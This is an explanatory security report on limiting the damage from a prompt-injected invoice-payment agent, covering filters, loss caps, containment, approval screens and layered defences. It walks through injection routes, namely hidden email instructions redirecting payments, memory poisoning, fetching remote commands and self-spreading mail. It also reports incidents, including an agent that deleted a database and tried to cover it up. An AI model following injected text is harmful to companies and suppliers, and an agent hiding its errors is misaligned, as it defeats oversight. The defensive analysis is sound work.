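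Given this assumption, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The filter may train on data and query the model beforehand, but it cannot access the model's weights. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state the same condition, that the filter must use substantially less compute than the model it guards.

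The theorem is about prompts, but the situation is similar when a small classifier screens an email before an agent reads it. Many companies use filters much smaller than their models because a large filter would be slow and expensive. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that such a filter will protect every model against every text.

The theorem does not show that the invoice agent's model is one that no low-compute filter can protect. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the conference version of the paper, adds experiments in which two content filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. These were ordinary jailbreaks, so the result shows that the two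 filters were weak but does not test the theorem. The theorem also does not predict how many everyday injections a filter will miss. The hidden text in the Harlow email is in plain language, which a small classifier can also process.

A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, even filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns cases where harm is hard to determine, and Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Software can easily recognise a payment to an account that is not in the ledger.

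*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a more general difference between filtering text and blocking actions. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block all forbidden texts and nothing else if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text belongs to it. A perfect filter would itself be such a program. If the set is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many errors, but these may be rare in practice, and the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. By contrast, a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can perfectly enforce a ban on any specific set of actions, though the company still has to choose the right set.

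The company could test a single email by running a copy of the invoice agent on it in isolation and seeing which payments the copy requests. This would take about as much computation as running the agent itself, so it would not be a low-computation filter in Ball and colleagues' sense. The company would also need a way to decide whether the payments were right.

In June 2026, NIST announced a related proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks and regularly updating the guardrails. He also advises operators to plan how to limit an attack's impact and recover quickly.

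### Detection time and evidence

A detector that misses some attacks can still limit the losses if it notices others early enough. The time that matters runs from the first harmful action until someone or something stops the agent:

`maximum loss ≤ payments per minute × minutes until stopped × limit per payment`

Suppose a hijacked invoice agent makes six payments a minute, each at the 5,000-euro limit. The company could lose 300,000 euros if an employee responds after ten minutes, but probably only 5,000 euros if software suspends the agent within a second of the first payment. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring how many minutes a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security notes that agents act in milliseconds. The guidance therefore calls for software that suspends an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

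False alarms can delay the response to an attack, because an employee with 235 alarms to check may not reach the real ones for hours. Suspending the agent automatically for every alarm would avoid that delay but keep interrupting the agent's work. A company might therefore use automatic suspension only for a few strong signals, such as a payment to a new account soon after a flagged email, and have people review the rest.

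The original Harlow attack succeeds with a single payment, so an alarm raised afterwards cannot prevent it, though the company may still have time to recall the money. To stop the payment, the company has to hold it until the check is finished. This delay does little harm if the invoice is not due for several days.

Attackers who need several attempts give the company more chances to notice them. If a detector catches half of all hostile emails and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five. However, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and attackers can practise on their own copy of the detector if it is publicly available. Grouping the alarms by sender would make repeated attempts easier to spot among the day's false alarms.

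An alarm also gives investigators a starting point. They can use the sender and account number in the flagged email to search other mailboxes for copies and to check whether any agent has already paid the account. They can also warn Harlow that someone may be using its mailbox. To investigate, they need a complete log that the agent cannot alter. In the case Merveille described, a separate copy of the raw web traffic records would have preserved the evidence missing from the agent's log.

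## Limiting and undoing the damage of a hijacked agent

An agent's blast radius is the most harm it can do between being hijacked and being stopped. It depends on the agent's permissions, how fast it can act and how long the hijack lasts. A company can estimate it without predicting attacks, because it does not depend on the wording of the hostile text.

Some harms are easy to undo. The company can cancel a draft email or a payment that the bank has not yet released. A settled transfer is much harder to recover, because the attacker may already have moved the money. If a stranger has read the suppliers' bank details, the company cannot undo the disclosure. Anthropic used a similar scale to grade harmful actions by its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

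This sorting should determine which controls come first. Alarms and backups work after the event, so they are often enough for harm that the company can undo. For irreversible harm, a control has to act before the action takes effect. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that rates actions by reversibility and impact. Software blocks actions that are always forbidden, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The invoice agent's payments and outgoing mail therefore need attention before the files in its sandbox.

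### The loss calculation

The invoice agent could make six payments a minute of 5,000 euros each, or 300,000 euros in ten minutes. Suppose the company limits it to one payment every fifteen minutes, or four an hour, and at most 2,000 euros per payment. Larger invoices, including Harlow's, go to a clerk for approval. If a hijack lasts three hours, the agent can make 4 × 3 = 12 payments without approval and lose at most 12 × 2,000 = 24,000 euros.

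The ledger also holds the bank details of, say, 800 suppliers, and the agent can still send mail freely.

| Change to the controls | Most the agent can pay out | Supplier records it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 euros | 800 |
| Limit of 500 euros per payment | 6,000 euros | 800 |
| Agent stopped after 30 minutes | 4,000 euros | 800 |
| Both of these | 1,000 euros | 800 |
| 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts | 0 to new accounts, 24,000 euros to known suppliers | 800 |

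The 30-minute figure assumes that software enforces the 15-minute gap between payments. If the software only limited the agent to four payments per hour, the agent could make all four in the first minute and pay out 8,000 euros before anyone reacted.

With the hold, all payments to the attacker's account are still in the queue after three hours, so the company can cancel them. Hostile text could still cause early or incorrect payments to known suppliers, but the company can ask for that money back or deduct it from later invoices.

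None of these changes affects the last column. One email can carry all 800 records, and the agent can send it within seconds of reading the hostile text. Outbound network rules do not help if the mail server is a permitted destination. To protect the records, the company has to restrict what the agent can read or put in its mail, or hold each message for review.

Three hours may also be optimistic. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. That incident did not involve prompt injection, but it shows how long an agent's unauthorised action can go unnoticed. At four payments an hour around the clock, a hijacked agent could pay out about 13.8 million euros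 in 72 days. The company would presumably notice the missing money sooner, but if it keeps only 30,000 euros in the account the agent pays from, it cannot lose more than that however long the hijack lasts, unless something refills the account automatically.

### How these limits fail

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen copy. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team could often collect agents' credentials in test attacks and use them elsewhere. If the invoice agent's token expires after fifteen minutes, the stolen copy does too. But an attacker who steers the agent through an email needs no copy, because the agent's own software keeps renewing the token. If the payment service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, even a revoked token works until it expires, which leaves time for another payment.

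A limit on each payment does not cap the total, and even with a limit on each agent, losses can add up across the company. If ten departments run the same invoice agent and the same hostile email reaches all of them, the company could lose 240,000 euros in three hours. A shared limit would cap the combined loss, but one hijacked agent could then use up the allowance and block the others' payments.

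Delayed execution helps only if someone or something checks the payment during the delay. The hold is useful against the false message about Harlow's new bank. Even if the clerk believes the message and updates the ledger, the hold applies because the account is new, and the company has a day to check with Harlow. It should call the number already on file rather than email, because an intruder in Harlow's mailbox could answer an email.

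Backups protect against deletion and tampering. According to Help Net Security, the SANS and AWS guidance calls for immutable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could delete the copies along with the originals. An agent can also destroy data without any attacker. In *From Servant to Surrogate*, Misenar (2025) mentions a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database and then tried to cover up the mistake. However, a false entry that nobody notices for a month will be in a month of backups, and backups cannot undo a data leak.

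### Suspending the agent

Rittenhouse and Johnson wrote their guidance with three AWS security specialists as a chapter of a 2026 SANS eBook on cloud security. AWS's *Agentic security* summarises the approach to incidents as automated and tiered, where some kinds of behaviour trigger immediate containment and others call for human judgement. An abstract that the SANS Institute published for a related AWS-sponsored session sets the goal of containing and repairing incidents "in seconds, not hours".

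According to Help Net Security, the guidance calls for containment on four layers at once. For the invoice agent, this would mean that software:

1. revokes the agent's credentials and ends its sessions;
2. blocks its outgoing connections;
3. disables its tools and freezes its current state;
4. restricts its access to data and records more detail in the logs.

Each layer covers gaps in the others. For example, revoking credentials may not stop the agent from paying with a token that is still valid, but disabling the payment tool does. Freezing the agent's state preserves its context and memory for investigators. The company also has to freeze the payment queue, or the bank may release a held payment the next day, even after the agent has stopped.

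The guidance calls default-deny for tool calls the most critical pattern in agent security. Under default-deny, a reference monitor refuses any call that no rule allows. High-impact actions go to a person for review, however confident the system is. Suspending the agent deals with misuse of calls the rules allow.

A single fraudulent payment of normal size may not cross any threshold for suspending the agent. If the thresholds are too low, an outsider could shut down the accounts department by sending emails that set off alarms. The company could respond to a flagged email by suspending only payments connected to the supplier involved, and suspend the whole agent only on stronger evidence.

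Four of the five people who wrote the guidance work at AWS, which sells security tools for agents, and the published summaries do not measure how much loss these steps prevent. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) offers some support from the experience of AWS's incident team. It reports that the fastest teams had prepared how they would manage agents' identities, collect logs and decide on containment, and that they did not have more tools or people. For the invoice agent, this preparation would include deciding who may suspend it and who pays urgent invoices in the meantime.

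### What an approver needs to see

Harlow Paper's invoice for 3,200 euros is above the agent's new limit, so a clerk has to approve the payment. Suppose the approval request shows the correct supplier, amount and open order, but not the account number, which is the attacker's. The clerk approves the payment.

The problem is worse if the model writes the approval request, because it has read the hostile text and may describe the payment misleadingly. Software outside the model should take the account number from the actual payment call and display it next to the number in the ledger. It should also limit the approval to that exact call, so that the clerk has to approve the payment again if the agent changes the account number afterwards.

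*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the final call looks harmless even to a reviewer who sees every detail. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file name is not suspicious. The reviewer has to know what the file contains and what the user asked for to see the problem.

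In a test of four approval screens, 80 volunteers each used one screen and made twelve decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
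| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last screen used facts already shown and added only a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the study does not settle whether stating a request's effect helps. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

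Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software behind that screen blocked actions it judged to be violations or could not assess. Runs in which an agent caused unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. The two tests used different cases, so comparing them cannot measure the difference between software and people. The results still suggest that software should block the violations it can recognise and leave unclear cases to people.

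The clerk's approval screen would be only as reliable as this software. In a further check, the monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to decide the other six. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make reviewers trust it too much. They therefore link each statement in a summary to the recorded events behind it, and propose testing whether people notice deliberately false summaries.

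The software also has to wait for the user's answer before acting. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from January 2026 in which Notion AI, an assistant for workplace documents, saved its edits before the user had approved them, so data could leak before the user decided.

### Approval fatigue

Even a clear approval prompt does not help if the user stops reading it. People pay less attention to requests after approving many of them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, though this does not prove they are careless, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

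Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Paid testers rejected about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative, but the decline within sessions still suggests that repetition reduces attention.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the least detailed screen. One likely reason is that half the requests were unsafe, which kept the reviewers alert. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session, which is closer to conditions in an accounts department where attacks are rare.

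Other studies also found that people approve many actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% to 66.8% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on the type of permission system. In an initial sample of 94 people, the version with user-written rules did worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than the version that relied on human approval.

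Many people eventually bypass permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent acted without a prompt because the user had chosen automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups. According to Anthropic, 25% of its users' interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

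*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The company's payment software should therefore not stop requiring approval for Harlow's payments because a clerk has repeatedly approved them. The study also suggests that approval prompts could show whether an action can be undone. A clerk could then spend less time on a payment that she can cancel until tomorrow and more on an email that is sent immediately.

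Asking users to approve a whole plan interrupts them less often than asking about each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but they evidently do not approve them automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses this option among others and describes a trade-off between fatigue and security. Approving the invoice agent's plan in the morning would not protect against a false account number in an email the agent reads later.

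The choice of payment limit involves a related trade-off. Suppose the company receives 30 invoices a day, 6 of them above 2,000 euros and 20 above 500. Lowering the limit from 2,000 to 500 euros reduces the maximum unapproved loss over three hours from 24,000 to 6,000 euros, but the clerk must then approve 20 payments a day instead of 6. If she starts approving them without looking, the lower limit offers little protection, because an approved payment can be for any amount. The company might do better to keep the higher limit and ask her only about new accounts, changed account numbers and unusually large payments.

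### The promptware kill chain

The Harlow attack ends after one payment, but some attacks continue through several stages, a sequence that security specialists call a kill chain. Brodt and colleagues call hostile prompts that behave like malware "promptware", and divide promptware attacks into seven stages. The table applies these stages to the invoice agent.

| Stage | What happens | Where the company could interrupt it |
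|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's context | Screen incoming mail, or keep it away from the planning model |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to ignore its training or system prompt | Use a more resistant model |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which tools and data are available | Give the agent fewer tools and less data |
| Persistence | The text remains in memory or in a document the agent will read again | Check changes to memory and clean it regularly |
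| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker | Block unapproved network destinations |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Separate their permissions and check outgoing mail for copied instructions |
| Action on objective | The agent pays the attacker or leaks data | Limit or delay payments, or require approval |

An attack can skip stages or go through them in a different order. In this model, however, command and control requires persistence, so clearing the agent's memory can also end the attacker's remote control.

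Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, though their yearly counts add up to 22: none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack in their collection had more than five stages.

This trend may partly reflect the choice of cases, which were prominent incidents rather than a random sample. Many were demonstrations by researchers. The count also depends on a broad definition of persistence. EchoLeak, for instance, counts as a four-stage attack partly because the hostile email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it.

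The longer attacks give defenders more chances to stop them. A company that fails to recognise a hostile email may still stop it from changing the agent's memory, and if it misses that change, it may still block the attacker's next instructions. However, Brodt and colleagues found few defences for the middle stages. They list three kinds for command and control, three for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance.

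The original Harlow attack offers fewer opportunities to stop it. It needs no jailbreak, because the clerk asked the agent to pay invoices, and it doesn't have to persist or spread, so only the first and last stages remain. Three of the 36 attacks had just two stages, and another eleven had three. The company therefore needs controls on payments and outgoing mail even if it defends the middle stages well.

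Lateral movement also means that one agent's blast radius can understate the possible damage. In a 2024 demonstration called Morris II, hostile text led an email assistant to copy the text into its outgoing mail, which could then infect other assistants. If the invoice agent sent such mail to suppliers that also use agents, the company's 24,000-euro limit would not cap the suppliers' losses.

### Persistence and recovery

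Restarting an agent clears its context but may leave hostile text elsewhere. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the first, the text stays in an email, document or calendar invitation and affects the agent whenever the agent retrieves it. In the second, often called memory poisoning, the text gets into the agent's long-term memory, which software adds to later sessions automatically.

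In September 2024, a researcher showed that a web page could place instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they affected later conversations and continued to leak data. A month later, a related demonstration used the memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands that the attacker controlled.

Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on suppliers, and Harlow's email causes it to record the attacker's account as Harlow's new one. The company cancels the payment, deletes the email and restarts the agent. A month later, the agent reads its note and tries to pay the same account. The note contains no instruction, so a search for suspicious commands would probably miss it.

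To recover fully, the company would need to take these steps:

1. Suspend the agent, freeze its pending payments and emails, and save a copy of its memory, configuration and logs as evidence.
2. Use the logs to find when the hostile text first entered the context and what the agent changed afterwards.
3. Remove the text from the mailbox and from any shared documents or search indexes that the agent uses.
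4. Restore the agent's memory and configuration to a version from before the attack.
5. Check other agents that received its messages or used its files.
6. Issue new credentials, and test the agent without access to real payments before it returns to work.

The order of the recovery steps matters. If the company restores the agent's memory before removing the email from the mailbox, the agent may read the email again and save the same false note. If the company deletes everything immediately, investigators may be unable to tell how the attack began or how far it spread.

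Restoring an old version also removes legitimate notes made since then. With origin labels, the company could delete only the notes based on Harlow's email. Without them, somebody has to compare the newer notes with the ledger or other reliable records. Brodt and colleagues describe a simpler defence that regularly resets the agent's environment, but the agent then loses continuity between sessions. This may be acceptable for the invoice agent, since the ledger already holds most of what it needs to remember.

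Official guidance for AI incidents may not cover recovery from prompt injection. TechRadar reports that in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies consider those actions instructed. A company that follows this guidance still needs its own recovery plan for injections.

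If the agent has leaked the ledger, the company also has to warn its suppliers. Criminals who know a supplier's bank details and outstanding invoices can write more convincing payment requests and send them to the supplier's other customers too.

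## How the layers add up

Every control described so far leaves some way to hijack the invoice agent, so the company will want to combine several. The combination protects less if an attack that gets past one control is also likely to get past the next.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means arranging several controls so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. Running every email through three similar classifiers does not achieve this if a text that fools one fools them all. The ledger rule, which allows payments only to accounts listed in the ledger, adds depth to a classifier because clever wording has no effect on it.

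Suppose an attack does harm only if it gets past all *n* layers, and it gets past layer *i* with probability *pᵢ*. If the layers fail independently, the chance of harm is:

`P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ`

If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. Otherwise, the combined miss rate is 10% times the chance that an attack that gets past the first classifier also gets past the second. If both classifiers miss exactly the same attacks, that chance is 100%, and the pair still misses 10%.

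Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of attacks get past every classifier, perhaps because they read like ordinary business mail, and the classifiers make independent errors on the rest. If each classifier misses 10% overall, two together miss about 5.3% and three miss about 5.0%, and adding more never brings the rate below 5%.

An adaptive attacker can defeat similar layers even if their errors are independent. If two filters each miss 5% of known attacks, 0.25% get past both. But Nasr and colleagues got past several filters more than 90% of the time. If the two filters each missed 90% of attacks, 81% would get past both.

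Extra layers also block more legitimate work. If three layers each independently block 2% of legitimate payments, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

Some layers reduce the size of a loss instead of its probability. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe a framework with three phases: preparation before an incident, detection and containment during it, and recovery afterwards. Measures in the last two phases may not prevent the attack, but they affect what it costs:

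`expected loss per attempt = P(harm) × average loss when harm occurs`

If 0.2% of hostile emails hijack the invoice agent, and a hijacked agent can pay out at most 24,000 euros, the expected loss from payment fraud is at most 48 euros per hostile email. Cutting either the hijack rate or the maximum payout to a tenth would reduce this to 4.80 euros. Limiting the payout is more reliable, because an attacker who finds a more effective text can raise the hijack rate again but can't change a limit that the payment software enforces.

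### Shared causes of failure

Layers can fail together most obviously when two models read the same hostile text, but controls that involve no model can also share a weakness. The ledger rule, a CaMeL policy that requires an account number from the ledger, and an approval screen that compares the payment with the ledger all depend on the ledger being correct. If a false message persuades the clerk to enter the attacker's account there, all three let the payment through. The 24-hour hold can still stop it if someone phones Harlow, provided nobody has changed the phone number along with the account.

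Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same platform. In Maiti's healthcare design, the sandbox, the credential proxy and the network allowlists block different things, but the company sets up all three through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. An intruder with administrator rights there could presumably weaken all three at once. Maiti also found that the nine agents had come to run different software versions, with inconsistent security controls on different machines, so an attacker can look for a machine where an engineer forgot to install a layer.

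Sometimes one layer undermines another. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor (CVE-2026-22708), which automatically approved commands on an allowlist. An attacker who had tampered with the agent's environment could make those commands run his own code, and the allowlist helped him by removing the approval step. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532) let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of its sandbox, so the sandbox added little protection against a hijacked agent.

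### Four defences measured together

Paul and Nandy tested four defences separately and in combination on their six-agent system, so their results can be compared with the formula. They signed messages, detected anomalies, restricted each agent to the tools for its role, and put a sanitiser at every boundary between agents. The sanitiser checks the format and length of each message and uses a small classifier to look for instructions.

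To predict the combined result, we can multiply the original success rate by the share of successful attacks that each defence leaves. For attacks through tool results, in the order signing, sanitiser, tool restrictions and anomaly detection, this gives:

`43% × (43/43) × (9.5/43) × (34/43) × (38/43) ≈ 6.6%`

| Route of the attack | Instructions in system prompts only | Best single defence | All four, predicted if independent | All four, observed |
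|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

On every route, the combination did better than the best single defence. On three routes, it also did better than the formula predicts, which can happen when defences stop different kinds of attack. Suppose half the attacks are of kind A and half are of kind B, and both kinds succeed 40% of the time without defences. One defence stops every A and another stops every B. Each defence alone halves the overall success rate to 20%, so multiplying their effects gives a predicted rate of 10% for the pair, but together they stop every attack. If both defences stopped only A, the success rate with both would still be 20%.

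Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, which Paul and Nandy call cascading, succeeded more often than predicted, possibly because the defences overlap. For example, the tool restrictions and the anomaly detector may both stop an attack in which hostile text leads the orchestrator to send a task to the wrong agent, but both may miss an attack that corrupts a result travelling along its usual route.

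The gaps are too uncertain to establish either explanation. There were three kinds of cascading attack with 50 texts each, so the formula predicts about 2 successes in 150 attempts, and about 5 were observed. If the true rate were 1.3%, chance would produce at least 5 successes roughly one time in 20. The prediction is also uncertain because the 4.5% rate for anomaly detection rests on only about seven successes. Paul and Nandy also report the highest rate among three models for each attack, so the formula may multiply rates from different models, which could make the prediction too high or too low.

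None of the four published combined rates matches a whole number of successes in 150 or 200 attempts, so Paul and Nandy must have calculated them in a way they do not explain. They report an overall rate of 4.2% with all defences, but weighting the four routes by their number of attacks gives 3.2%. The same weighting does reproduce their overall starting rate of 31.2%.

The attacks are a more serious limitation, because Paul and Nandy revised their texts to get around the instructions in the system prompts but not the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers had success rates above 85% against leading defences. They argue that signatures and tool restrictions make adaptation harder, because wording alone cannot defeat them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The system was also small, and Paul and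 Nandy expect that anomaly detection may need approximations in deployments with hundreds of agents.

The study therefore supports combining these defences, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often an attack would get past them in another system. Combining them added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task in which the agents exchanged 15 messages.

### The argument for detection and limited consequences

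Many of the recommendations in the previous sections rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Some injections will get through to the reasoning layer and influence it.
2. Some of those will do harm using only actions that the agent is permitted to take.
3. The harm then depends on what the agent can reach and how long the hijack lasts.
4. The company can put bounds on both.

If all four premises are true, a company can limit its losses without recognising every attack, and it should spend part of its effort doing so. Each faces a serious objection.

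The assumption that injections will reach the reasoning layer does not hold for the planner in a design like CaMeL, because that planner never reads untrusted text. This rules out a whole class of attacks, but hostile text can still influence the values that go into the plan. A company that assumes every agent will eventually be hijacked may overlook this option.

One objection to the claim about permitted actions is that the permissions are too broad. If the agent can pay any account, the company should narrow that permission instead of preparing for theft. This objection is right for the original Harlow attack, where the ledger rule is the better remedy.

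Narrower permissions don't stop every attack. In Paul and Nandy's tests, the tool restrictions blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%. The remaining attacks must have worked through permitted tools or through false output. Better rules would probably have stopped some of them, but a rule that checks only the agent's requests can't distinguish an attacked run from a normal one when the requests are the same.

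If the agent can do all the damage in one action, such as emailing all 800 supplier records, the harm depends only on the agent's reach, and time matters less than the third premise suggests. Harm can also spread beyond the agent, as when the clerk acts on a false report from it.

The claim that a company can bound reach and time is trivially true, since it can always switch the agent off. The objection is that bounds loose enough for the agent to do its job may be too loose to contain an attack. For example, an agent that answers suppliers' questions in free text needs access to information about their orders, and every reply could leak some of it.

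Talk of layers can make this problem worse by excusing an unsafe deployment. A project team may list a classifier, a sandbox, signed messages and an audit log, and conclude that the agent is well protected, even though none of the four reliably stops it from emailing the ledger to an intruder in Harlow's mailbox. Losses can be capped, but that justifies deployment only if the company and everyone else affected can accept the capped loss. The suppliers would suffer much of the harm if their bank details leaked, and nobody has asked them whether they accept that risk.

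Limits are useful regardless of how often injections succeed, because they also reduce the harm from the agent's own mistakes. Help Net Security reports that OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, uses the Replit agent that deleted a production database to illustrate that safety and security failures go through the same permissions. No attacker was involved, but one could have misused the same access. A payment limit likewise caps the loss whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake by the agent causes it.

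### Reduce risk, demand guarantees or refuse to deploy

Paul and Nandy favour layering defences to reduce risk. They cite a survey that concluded no single defence combines high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay, and infer that protection has to come from several architectural controls. Maiti takes a similar view, though he trusts his prompt layer least. Layering suits agents that do varied work because it doesn't require a complete plan in advance, but the remaining risk is hard to measure, as the six-agent study shows.

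CaMeL and FIDES put structural guarantees first. Within its stated limits, such a guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a measured success rate cannot ensure. The drawbacks are lost flexibility and the work of writing policies and labels. These are probably acceptable for the invoice agent, whose routine payments follow the same few steps every day.

David C of the NCSC goes further for some uses, advising against using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable. This is the safest choice for the system in question, but if a company refuses to deploy agents, its employees may still adopt tools that it cannot see or limit. Only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting such use, according to IBM data that OWASP cites. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on generative AI security, told an audience in June 2026 that "people hiding and not doing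 AI is a vulnerability", as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The possibility of unapproved use is a reason to offer a safer alternative, such as an agent that prepares payments for a clerk, but it does not make an intolerable risk acceptable.

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, combines parts of all these positions. Help Net Security reports that the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while this one cites documented vulnerabilities and breaches for nearly every risk category. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its top ten risk categories for agents.

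The new edition also introduces a matrix for deciding whether a company's controls match its agents. One axis has six types of deployment, from tools that employees use without approval to agents that the company built itself. The other has four levels of governance:

- At level 0, the company does not recognise that agents pose distinct risks.
- At level 1, it experiments without defined limits on what agents may do.
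- At level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner, logs and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically.
- At level 3, it monitors continuously, enforces policies through software and can pause an agent with a kill switch.

The invoice agent is the last type, a custom agent built in-house. If a clerk approved large payments and someone reviewed the logs each month, the company would be at about level 2. Automatic suspension and live monitoring would move it towards level 3.

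The matrix marks mismatched combinations in red. Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leads, told the June audience, "Don't operate in the red cells." A company in a red cell can either add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are enough. This is a more flexible version of the advice not to deploy, because the company can keep an agent with fewer powers.

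Fogel, whose employer Pillar Security sells AI security products, argues that monitoring must work as fast as the agents, with live records of normal behaviour, real-time containment and short-lived credentials. The matrix is a judgement about organisational readiness, so a green cell does not mean that a particular attack will fail. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. It expects the standard to extend its guidance towards practical enforcement while agents run.

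### The invoice agent's controls compared

The number of controls the company has is a poor measure of its safety, because only some of them apply to any given hijack. The ledger rule, the hold on new accounts and the clerk's approval can each stop a payment to the attacker, but none applies to an email that leaks supplier records. The table is accurate only if each control works as designed.

| Control | Question it answers | Hijack it stops | Hijack it leaves |
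|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | How strongly does the model resist planted instructions? | Most attempts, without a guarantee | A text that the model still follows |
| Mail signatures | Did Harlow's server send exactly this message? | A stranger's email with Harlow's address forged | An email from an intruder in Harlow's real mailbox |
| Agent identity and access token | Which program is making the request, and may it use this tool? | Use of a forbidden tool, such as one that edits the ledger | Misuse of the payment and mail tools |
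| Ledger rule | Does the account number belong to a listed supplier? | Payment to an account that is not in the ledger | Early payment to a real supplier, or payment to a false account that the clerk has added |
| Separated planning, as in CaMeL | Did the clerk's request lead to this step, and may its values come from this source? | An extra step, such as sending the ledger to a stranger | A false amount or order number from a permitted source |
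| Sandbox and outbound network rules | Which files and addresses can the agent's programs reach? | A script that uploads the ledger to an unknown server | A leak through the permitted mail server |
| Classifier on incoming text | Does this text look like an injection? | Hidden instructions with familiar wording | A plain false statement that Harlow has changed banks |
| Check on each action | Does this action fit the clerk's request? | Sending the ledger to a stranger during invoice work | A requested payment with the wrong account number |
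| Anomaly detection | Does the agent's behaviour differ from its usual pattern? | Most of a run of forty payments on a morning that usually has ten | One early payment of normal size to a known supplier |
| Clerk's approval | Does a person who sees the real account number agree to the payment? | A large payment whose account number does not match the ledger | A payment below the limit, or one that the clerk approves without reading |
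| Payment limits | How much can the agent pay out, and how fast? | Losses above 24,000 euros in three hours | Losses below that amount, and a leak of all 800 supplier records |
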